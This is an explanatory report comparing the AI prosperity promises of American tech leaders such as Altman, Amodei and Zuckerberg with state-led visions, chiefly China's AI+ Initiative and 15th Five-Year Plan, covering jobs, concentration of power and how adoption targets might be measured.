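# State-led visions of AI prosperity compared with Silicon Valley's promise of abundance

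## What is being compared, and is the comparison fair?

Two groups make most of the public promises about how artificial intelligence (AI) will bring prosperity. The abundance narrative comes from the leaders of American AI companies and the technologists and investors around them, who expect advanced AI to make intelligence, and then most goods and services, cheap and plentiful. State-led visions are the official accounts of governments, above all those of China and the Gulf monarchies. These governments promise prosperity from AI whose aims they set and whose means they largely plan, finance or own.

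Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, summarised the abundance narrative in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that a society with plenty of both, and good governance, could in theory have anything else. He argued that once robots can build more robots and data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies previously out of reach.

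Two months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), addressed to every provincial government and ministry. The AI+ Initiative aims to put AI into almost every part of the economy and society by 2035. The council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it promises that all people will share in the benefits.

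### The basic terms

Altman and the State Council have different levels of technology in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work, though usage varies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, reports that "superintelligence" can mean AI that surpasses the brightest individuals in every field, or AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Altman wrote that superintelligence was close, and the size of his claim depends on which meaning he intended.

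American officials have since added another meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order by President Donald Trump to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). An American official who praises "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. Only the older sense matters when asking whether a government is trying to build something far beyond human ability.

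Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download and run. Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls. The distinction matters for diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, because a hospital or factory can adapt an open-weight model on its own machines without asking the developer. The State Council's percentages are targets for diffusion, and a country could meet them with models some way behind the best.

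### Sociotechnical imaginaries

The concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries", from science and technology studies, is wide enough to cover both Altman's essay and the State Council's programme. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed it in a 2009 study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. *Containing the Atom* found that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

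Jasanoff and Kim called such ideas sociotechnical imaginaries. In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a book of case studies she edited with Kim, Jasanoff refined the definition, describing imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that rest on a shared understanding of the social order that science and technology can bring about. An imaginary is therefore a shared picture of a good future reached through technology, which people act out in public and institutions support. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas, which are more explicit, goal-directed and politically accountable. By that test, the 70% target belongs to a policy agenda. The imaginary is the picture of a modernised "smart society" behind the target,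 much of which readers have to infer.

The 2009 version of the concept applied to nations. *Shaping the future*, a review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne of 306 papers that use the concept, traces how the 2015 definition extended it to corporations, social movements and professional societies. This extension needs a defence because companies lack the sovereignty and coercive power of states. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of essays by lab leaders, defends it on the grounds that company leaders and state officials play the same role. A chief executive who addresses humanity about its future helps to set the terms on which people imagine that future and presents the company as its proper steward, as officials do for the state when they write a national science strategy. For Barkett, the important difference is that companies exercise this influence without the formal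 democratic accountability of governments.

That contrast works for elected governments but is much weaker for China and the Gulf monarchies, whose citizens cannot vote out the officials who wrote a national plan. A single essay may also not be "collectively held." The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner uses a narrower term, "vanguard vision," for a future projected by the people closest to a technology. That term probably fits Altman's essay better. A vanguard vision becomes a full imaginary only as investors, employees and officials come to share it.

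### What four national strategies had in common

The nearest precedent for comparing Chinese and Western visions of AI covers only governments. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read fourteen official documents published between 2017 and 2021 from China, the United States, France and Germany. They looked for themes common to all four countries, then asked what kind of society each government hoped AI would produce.

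Leaders made much the same argument everywhere. They described AI as an inevitable upheaval, either a break with all earlier history or the next in a line of industrial revolutions. They called it a necessity because rival nations would otherwise pull ahead; the German government warned that "the fast beat the slow". Then they stressed that the outcome was uncertain and offered their own leadership as the answer. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that these steps do not fit together well. If AI is an unstoppable historical force, it is hard to see what leaders could steer. Altman's essay has the same tension. He announced that the takeoff had started and that humanity was past the event horizon, and then proposed a path for society to choose.

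The societies that the four governments hoped to reach differed sharply.

| Country | Documents | What AI is for, in the official account |
|---|---|---|
| China | Development plan, three-year action plan, white paper on standards | Higher living standards, and social order through monitoring, forecasting and early warning |
| United States | Summit proceedings, two defence strategies, executive order, research task force | Stronger workers and industry, through free markets and fewer barriers to innovation |
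| France | Expert report, speech by President Emmanuel Macron, government web page | Human flourishing, with industrial policy for health care and clean transport |
| Germany | AI strategy, high-tech strategy, comments on a European white paper | Manufacturing, within liberal values such as self-determination |

Governments can also attach money and rules to the futures they describe. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this can lock a country into the path its leaders announced, partly because leaders who make bold public promises come under pressure to deliver. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They concentrated on rhetoric and largely left aside policies and budgets, so their evidence does not show how far any government acted on its own rhetoric.

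Their reading of China relies heavily on passages about social governance, including one in which the planners hope that AI will "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". But the same 2017 plan also presents AI as a way to help with an ageing population and environmental limits. In 2025 the State Council listed governance fifth among six priority fields, after science, industry, consumption and people's livelihoods. The texts alone do not show whether the government's emphasis shifted in those eight years or the scholars picked out the more striking passages.

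### Why an essay and a plan are hard to compare

Nobody has to obey a chief executive's essay, but the State Council's "Opinions" is a type of directive that Chinese ministries and provinces turn into their own plans, even though the title suggests a set of views in English. It is not a law, however, and officials can carry it out with more or less zeal.

Essays are also easy to abandon. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Seventeen months earlier, Altman had ended his essay with the hope of scaling smoothly "through superintelligence". A quotation from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what he wants now. Governments change course too. Bareis and Katzenbach note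 that American AI policy changed direction substantially after the 2016 election.

Essays do have effects. Research on technological expectations finds that confident promises attract investment and talent, which makes the promises more likely to come true. Barkett draws on this research, as do Bareis and Katzenbach. It is one reason to read the essays with their audience in mind, which in Altman's case includes investors, possible recruits and regulators. Barkett grants that a sceptic could explain such writing by self-interest, since talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and humanitarian language lowers the risk of regulation. He thinks this explanation is incomplete, because executives who write this way also create the role of steward that they then claim. Even so, the possibility of self-interest is reason enough to check the promises against what the companies do.

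The State Council writes for officials, who need targets, deadlines and a division of labour, so the omission of a topic is weak evidence of what leaders think about it. A directive to provincial governments would probably leave out superintelligence even if leaders in Beijing thought about it every day, because a provincial bureau can do nothing with the idea. Similarly, an essayist may care about the unemployed and still leave out the details of unemployment insurance.

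The comparison is fairer when it sets companies against companies and governments against governments. Chinese chief executives have ambitions of their own. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, alongside Meta among the established companies that pursue such goals, and they cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. The American government issues plans and executive orders that can be compared with Chinese ones. Readers can check all these ambitions and plans against budgets, laws and company spending.

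Censorship is harder to correct for. The Chinese state restricts public debate, so a lack of published objections to the AI+ Initiative doesn't prove that people agree with it. Critics of OpenAI face no comparable restriction, and that alone can make the American vision look more contested. But not all enthusiasm for AI in China comes from the state. Bareis and Katzenbach cite research showing that private companies dominated positive coverage of AI in Chinese media, much as they do in Western countries, although the Chinese government promoted AI more strongly than governments elsewhere.

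Translation also complicates the comparison. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security from deliberate harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the State Council's call for anquan as a call for "security and controllability", but "safety and controllability" would be equally possible. The first version may make English readers think of hackers and foreign spies, and the second of a malfunctioning AI system. A Chinese official can mean either or both, and only the context shows which. Counting how often "AI safety" appears in English translations is therefore a poor way to measure how seriously China takes the risk of accidents.

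### Neither side is a bloc

"Western" and "Silicon Valley" are not the same thing. Bareis and Katzenbach describe the French vision as statist, in contrast to the American preference for free markets, so a leading role for the state is not a peculiarity of Asia or the Gulf. Americans also disagree among themselves. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one representative text from each of three camps, all of them American:

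- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, warns that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and wants international action to halt or strictly regulate its development.
- The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that technology can solve every material problem, and treats regulation as an obstacle to growth.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute puts marginalised communities first, and defends the right to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them.

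Only Andreessen's text belongs to the abundance narrative. One text per camp is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the narrative has determined opponents at home.

The label "non-Western" covers governments that all give the state a large role but may have little else in common. China has large AI companies of its own and is trying to replace American chips with domestic ones. The Gulf monarchies invest through state-owned funds and rely heavily on American chips and partners. South Korea, whose state made nuclear power a national development project, is a democracy and an American ally.

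### Four points of comparison

Despite these difficulties, both Altman and the State Council take positions, openly or by implication, on four matters that allow a comparison.

The two visions can be compared on who drives progress and who gains. Altman credits progress to scientific insight and a "flywheel" in which profits from AI pay for more infrastructure, while the State Council relies on forward-looking planning and separate policies for each sector. They sound alike on who gains. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, and the State Council promises benefits for all. Any difference there must lie in how the gains would reach people.

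They also differ over which risks count. Altman puts the alignment problem first, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The State Council's word is anquan, which has the broad meaning already described. Finally, they differ over whether superintelligence is the aim. Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. The State Council's stated goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 concern adoption, economic growth and public governance, not superintelligence.

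## What future do Silicon Valley's leaders promise?

The best-known statements of the abundance narrative are essays by company leaders. Altman wrote one in 2021, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, and returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a much longer essay in October 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, followed in August 2026. All three expect AI to make people far richer and healthier, but they disagree about how this would happen and what people would then do for a living.

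### Altman's argument, step by step

*The Gentle Singularity* is written as a forecast but makes a five-step argument. Altman gives some support for two of the steps, faster research and cheaper computing, and largely assumes the other three.

Altman begins by claiming that intelligence and energy, by which he means ideas and the ability to make them happen, have long been the main limits on human progress. He doesn't argue for this premise and mentions the need for good governance only in brackets, although planning laws can stop a country with clever engineers and cheap power from building houses.

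Next, AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Altman notes that scientists already say they are two or three times more productive than before. He imagines AI compressing a decade of research into a year, or even a month. He calls today's tools a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. This step has gained support since he wrote. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei reported that AI writes all or almost all of the code for some engineers at Anthropic. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI systems to do perhaps a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

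In the third step of Altman's argument, people would make the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means. Those robots would then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman presents this as a hypothetical. He doesn't say what a robot that can run a mine would cost, and the only date he gives is a guess that robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027.

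If machines build the data centres, human labour largely drops out of the cost of intelligence and energy makes up most of what remains, so the price of intelligence would fall towards the price of electricity. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. If electricity cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar would power about 29,000 such queries. But prices would fall with costs only if competition forced companies to pass on the savings.

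Electricity must also stay cheap while demand for it rises sharply. In January 2026, Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, called electrical power the limiting factor for AI, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He said chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply outside China was growing by only a few per cent a year. Three months earlier, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman had discussed energy as the binding constraint on building chips. In his essay, he predicts abundant energy without explaining where it will come from.

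In the last step, the world grows rich so fast that it can afford a new social contract, which Altman expects to emerge gradually over decades. He relies on an analogy with the industrial revolution, after which people found new work and new things to want. Even if the analogy holds, growth only makes generous policies affordable, and governments still have to adopt them.

Some sympathetic readers also had doubts. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from a newsletter that favours rapid growth, raises the question of whether the timeline is too optimistic and too short.

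### Amodei's century of biology in a decade

Amodei examined Altman's starting premise in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), eight months before Altman published it. He imagines "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks what would still limit such a system.

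Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, and extra intelligence likewise adds little once something else runs short. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

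Amodei infers that a large supply of brilliant AI researchers could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. Five to ten years would then bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments must follow others and cells take time to grow. Within five to ten years, he thinks medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

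Amodei admits that the tenfold figure is a guess. His evidence comes from successful discoveries and leaves out equally able people who spent years on ideas that failed, so it may overstate what talent alone can achieve.

He is less confident about economics. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, which he says would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, income would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would come close to China's level of about $13,000 only at the end of his range. Population growth would lower these figures.

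Amodei at first expected less than Altman from AI that improves AI. In 2024 he thought it would probably happen, but that the other limits would reduce its effect. By 2026 he worried that whoever led in AI could use each generation to build the next and become difficult to catch.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shares the emphasis on science and sees superintelligent AI as the ultimate tool for speeding up discovery.

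### Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg expects progress to come from ordinary people with powerful tools. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) presents individual empowerment as the source of prosperity. It describes the main purpose of superintelligence as invention rather than automation. Everyone would have a personal agent working around the clock on their health, finances, career and hobbies. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and auction additional computing power.

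Zuckerberg prefers invention because a person can ask only so many questions in a day, while there is no limit to the useful things AI could invent. He also argues that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, and cites the Wright brothers, who worked in a bicycle shop and believed that people could fly. Such cases show that outsiders can make important inventions, but not that they make most of them. Some of Zuckerberg's own examples of AI-assisted invention come from institutions, including Meta, whose researchers use AI to design crystals for augmented-reality glasses.

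### Will people still have jobs?

The leaders disagree most sharply about work. Musk believes abundance requires the end of necessary labour. He told the World Economic Forum that future output would equal the average productivity of a robot multiplied by the number of robots, and that robots would outnumber people. If a service still depended on human workers, he argued, it would stay scarce and some people would go without. Fortune (2025) reported his guess that money would eventually become irrelevant. Musk has suggested a "universal high income" but has not explained how it would work.

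Zuckerberg predicts more employment over time. He argues that computing power will always be finite, so using it for one task means giving up another. If AI can invent something far more valuable than an office worker's output, it makes little sense to use that computing power to replace the worker. This tradeoff protects jobs only while computing power is scarce. If intelligence becomes almost as cheap as electricity, as Altman expects, companies can afford to do both. Meta's planned auction could also work against Zuckerberg's hopes, since a company that expects to save a salary may outbid a person with an untested idea.

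Amodei used to be closer to this view. In 2024 he thought as long as AI did only 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand and keep almost everyone employed, though he expected this to stop being true in the long run. In 2025 he predicted AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in 2026 he bet "pretty strongly" against the kind of recovery that followed earlier technologies.

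Amodei and Zuckerberg draw opposite lessons from the same history. Both recall that about 90% of people once lived by farming. Zuckerberg takes the later growth of other work as a reason for optimism. Amodei argues that farm workers could move to factories because farm machinery could not do factory work. He says AI has a much broader range of mental skills, so it would also be good at the new jobs. He adds that developers often remove its weaknesses within months.

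Amodei also responds to the principle of comparative advantage, on which Zuckerberg's argument about scarce computing power implicitly relies. According to this economic principle, people can still find paid work when AI is better at everything, as long as they specialise in the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei argues that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, even the small cost of dealing with a human may outweigh the benefit. Any wages that people did earn might be very low.

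Altman expects new jobs partly because people care about other people and "don't care very much about machines". Amodei doubts that this will save enough jobs, since many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. Altman's more recent remarks are less reassuring. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, reported that he expects superintelligence to do his job better than he could soon. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that GDP might plummet if deflation became permanent. Falling prices can reduce the money value of output even while people consume more.

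In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki rejected a future in which AI automates everything, calling it unfulfilling and dangerous. They said people's long-term role would be to decide what is worth doing, but they did not explain how this would earn anyone a living. They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

There is little evidence yet to settle the matter. Zuckerberg cites "recent statistics" without naming them, and Amodei agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. Much depends on whether new kinds of work appear faster than AI learns to do them.

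### Who should hold the technology?

All these leaders want the benefits to spread widely, but they worry about different concentrations of power. Altman opposes too much concentration of any kind. He would let society set broad limits and give users a lot of freedom within them.

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and he fears that it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, keep them from rivals and achieve military superiority. The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. This plan is hard to reconcile with Altman's wish to avoid concentrating AI in any country, at least until the coalition has shared what it holds.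 In 2026 Amodei added the concern that AI could create personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars, and that a small group might then control government policy.

Zuckerberg believes individuals should hold the balance of power, and he sees great danger in labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He says most of Meta's rivals build AI for companies, governments and other institutions. But he also wants the United States and its allies to lead, and supports export controls on chips. So his "everyone" includes people in rival countries as users, but he would slow those countries' labs.

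People could also have a personal agent without controlling the technology. Under Zuckerberg's plan, Meta would still train the leading models, build the data centres and run the auction. The "personal AGI" that Altman and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth has the same problem. Open-weight models would give users more independence, and Zuckerberg says Meta will soon resume releasing some open-source models.

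Musk trusts the market to spread AI. In his view, companies will seek as many customers as they can, costs will keep falling rapidly, and open models trail closed ones by perhaps a year. This plausibly explains how AI would reach users, but not how people without shares in the companies would receive any of the profits.

### Barkett's reading of two essays

Although the leaders disagree about the future, their essays may persuade readers in similar ways. Barkett compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. He used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording, omissions and a writer's position shape readers' picture of the world. He found four features that the essays share. He attributes them at least partly to the companies' position rather than the two men's personalities,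 because the essays appeared within weeks of each other and came from competitors with reasons to sound different.

| Move | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Rejects the role of prophet, then makes sweeping predictions | Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts a doubled human lifespan |
| Teleological naturalisation | Presents AI as the next stage of history, which hides the choices behind it | Altman traces a path from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" |
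| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a problem and quickly absorbs it into an optimistic story | Altman grants that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody wishes to be a lamplighter |
| Implicit indispensability | Describes a future that needs the company, without discussing its commercial interests | Amodei describes the benefits of powerful AI and barely mentions Anthropic |

Barkett acknowledges that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. He studied how the essays work as texts, so he cannot say whether they persuaded anyone. He also had no comparable company whose leader writes differently, so he could not test whether a frontier lab's position produces these moves.

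Barkett's reading also contains some errors. He attributes the phrase "quasi-religious" to Amodei, who objected to seeing technological goals in "essentially religious terms". He counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, which has at least three. More seriously, he claims that Amodei's opening cautions neither narrow the predictions nor make them less certain. But Amodei's list of limits leads him to doubt that a century of progress could fit into one year, and he says he is unsure whether AI will reduce inequality or help democracy. The description "qualified acknowledgment" fits Altman's short essay better than Amodei's long one.

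Later essays provide a rough test of the pattern. The sense of inevitability recurs in Amodei's 2026 essay, where he wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. But Zuckerberg makes his company's role explicit in his essay, praising Meta by name, criticising rival labs and explaining how he would sell computing power. This does not refute Barkett, who limited his claim to companies with a strong public emphasis on safety, but it suggests that the full pattern does not extend across the whole industry.

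Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI concern a future so distant and undefined that they are nearly impossible to verify now, and that this helps sustain attention and investment. The criticism fits Altman's speculation about space colonisation, but some of the promises have dates. Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of novel insights. In August 2026, Platformer reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Musk expects to sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027.

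## What future do governments in China, the Gulf and elsewhere promise?

While the essays from Silicon Valley start with a technology and describe what it could do for people, governments mostly start with goals they already had, such as higher incomes or an economy less dependent on oil, and plan to use AI to help reach them. Their promises are more modest than a doubled lifespan, and most have a target date.

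### China's AI+ Initiative

The State Council's AI+ Opinions of August 2025 set the targets of 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 as part of a longer timetable. The document also calls for China to integrate AI broadly and deeply with six fields by 2027 and to make the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, the whole country is meant to have entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society, a goal the council did not quantify.

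Well before the current AI boom, the Communist Party chose 2035 as the year by which China should have "basically" achieved socialist modernisation. According to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, this means technological and economic development under China's existing socialist system of government. Officials also call it "Chinese-style modernization", to make clear that they do not intend to copy the West. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, sets a more concrete target of doubling output per person between 2020 and 2035. That requires average growth of about 4.7% a year, compared with 20% in Amodei's dream scenario for developing countries.

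In China, AI is meant to speed up the development of "new quality productive forces", a phrase the country's leader, Xi Jinping, introduced in 2023 for growth that comes from new technology and higher productivity rather than from more workers and more construction. In Marxist terms, productive forces are the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to make things, and relations of production are the arrangements under which people own and organise them. The State Council expects AI to transform both, but it proposes much more on tools than on ownership. Its proposals on ownership mostly concern property rights in data and ways to pay the people who supply it.

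The six fields show how wide the programme is.

| Field | What the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Faster major discoveries, AI models built for science, research into how AI affects human judgement |
| Industry | AI at every stage from design to service, smarter farm machinery and crop breeding |
| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones, robots, wearable devices, apps that offer companionship |
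| People's livelihoods | New jobs, AI tutors, health assistants, help with care for old people, children and disabled people |
| Governance | Public services that anticipate needs, early warning of disasters and security threats, environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

The first row resembles Amodei's vision. Most of the others concern ordinary economic and administrative work, including the use of AI in public tenders. The council then lists what the fields will need, such as better models, data, computing power, trained people, finance and safeguards, and puts the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, in charge of coordination.

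The plan also instructs officials to step up propaganda to build "a broad and cohesive social consensus" around the initiative. Jasanoff treats collective agreement as a mark of an imaginary, and the plan makes building that agreement one of its tasks.

Officials have carried out at least one specific promise, the State Council's call for national pilot bases where companies can try out AI in realistic settings before they pay for it. By December 2026 there were more than 30, according to *China Focus* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. A base near Jinan, in eastern China, plans 20 demonstration projects for the software that factories use to design products and control production. Successful solutions are meant to become standards that other firms can follow at lower cost. The number of bases does not yet show that factories have become more productive.

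### What would 70% adoption mean?

The 70% adoption target is the best-known number in the AI+ Opinions and the least clear. The State Council's Chinese text applies it to new-generation smart devices, agents "and other" applications, which leaves the list of products open-ended. The United States Studies Centre found no guidance on how officials would measure adoption. The 70% could be a share of people, companies, devices or economic sectors.

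Well-informed readers have interpreted the figure differently. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, took it to mean adoption of AI applications within the six fields. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, an analyst's commentary, took it as a share of China's people, for whom AI would become as ordinary as mobile payments. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described the 2030 goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy.

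If the target refers to people, China is making fast progress. In June 2025, two months before the State Council published its targets, 515 million people in China, or 36.5%, used generative AI (Xinhua, *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*, 2025). A year later, more than 700 million did, or just over half (Xinhua, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*, 2026). Both percentages imply a base of about 1.4 billion, the entire population, so 70% would be roughly 990 million people. If China keeps adding users at the pace of the past year, it will come close to that number by the end of 2027.

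The 2030 target would be much harder to meet. Ninety per cent of the population is about 1.27 billion people, but China has 1.1 billion internet users, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The government would first have to bring a large number of people online, many of them presumably old or very young.

These figures also count people who use generative AI for any purpose. About three quarters of users ask it questions, and only about a third use it for work summaries, minutes or slides. The State Council's target named agents, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not using one.

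The figures for business are further apart. In December 2026, Xinhua cited NDRC data that put AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries above 80%. *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), published two months earlier in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30% as of June. Both figures may be accurate, since the NDRC could be counting industries in which some firms use AI, while the lower figure is a share of individual companies. But China passed its 2027 target a year early by the NDRC's measure and is less than halfway to it by the other.

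Foreign surveys do not settle the matter either. CSIS compared three of them:

- In 2024, the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones.
- In March 2025, the consultancy McKinsey found almost no difference between Greater China and North America, at 56% and 57%.
- In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States.

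Microsoft's estimate for China is less than half the official share from five months earlier, even though it excludes children and pensioners, who probably use AI less. The definition of a user evidently matters more than the date of the survey. It is therefore hard to say whether AI use is more widespread in China, whose whole strategy emphasises diffusion, than in the United States.

The target is vague, but its deadline is close enough to make ministries and provinces start projects now, and they have considerable freedom to choose ones that suit local conditions. But they may pursue the number for its own sake. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a precedent in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them,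 and Beijing is now trying to regain control over where they build. An office could similarly meet an adoption target by installing an agent that nobody uses.

Planners in individual sectors have set goals that are easier to count. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown's CSET, calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses of AI in factories by 2027. These targets measure activity, and a ministry could meet all of them without any gain in output or wages.

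Some people close to the programme seem aware of the problem. Zhu Keli, the founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first because its value there is easy to measure. In education, health care and public administration, Zhu advised steady expansion and warned against adopting AI just because others are.

### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

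China's Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics for DigiChina. The plan calls for a national network of computing centres, cheaper computing for small firms, domestic chips and software, and good datasets for fields such as energy and medicine. It lists "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, among the industries of the future, alongside nuclear fusion and quantum technology. It also calls for researchers to explore paths towards general AI, but sets no deadline.

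The AI+ Initiative has its own box in the plan, which covers the same six fields in somewhat more detail. For example, AI should help run the power grid, forecast the output of wind and solar plants, and assist with diagnosis in local clinics.

The State Council's target for the adoption of AI agents ranks lower than its fame suggests. In EUCLERA's translation of the plan, none of the 20 main indicators for 2030 is an AI adoption rate. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. Planners class that figure as "anticipatory", which means they expect it but do not require it, while the indicators for forest cover, grain capacity and air quality are binding.

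Experts disagree about how much the plan commits anyone to. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, called it "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued that five-year plans became high-level guidance long ago, and that the current one comes with real financial support, including a rapid increase in bank lending to technology firms. They can both be right, because the plan doesn't specify which models companies should build, but companies can tell from it where cheap credit and public contracts are likely to go.

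The plan looks less unusual beside the Trump administration's AI Action Plan than beside an essay by a chief executive. Chorzempa found striking similarities between the two government plans. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models despite the risks. They differ mainly on the role of the state. American officials mostly want to remove barriers, while Chinese officials want to build up domestic suppliers.

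*China is running multiple AI races*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes China's emphasis on adoption to both government policy and a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls have made worse. A country that cannot match its rival's computing power has good reason to emphasize uses for the models it has. China's priorities might change if chips became plentiful.

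### Which problems do Chinese planners want AI to solve?

China has real domestic weaknesses, and its government is more open about them than VandeHei suggests. VandeHei writes that much of the country's thinking on AI comes from these weaknesses, but that officials deliberately leave them out of their sales pitch. The Five-Year Plan acknowledges in its first chapter that demand is sluggish, that jobs and incomes are under considerable pressure, and that a changing population brings new challenges. AI is among the remedies for all three problems, though it is a more plausible remedy for some than for others.

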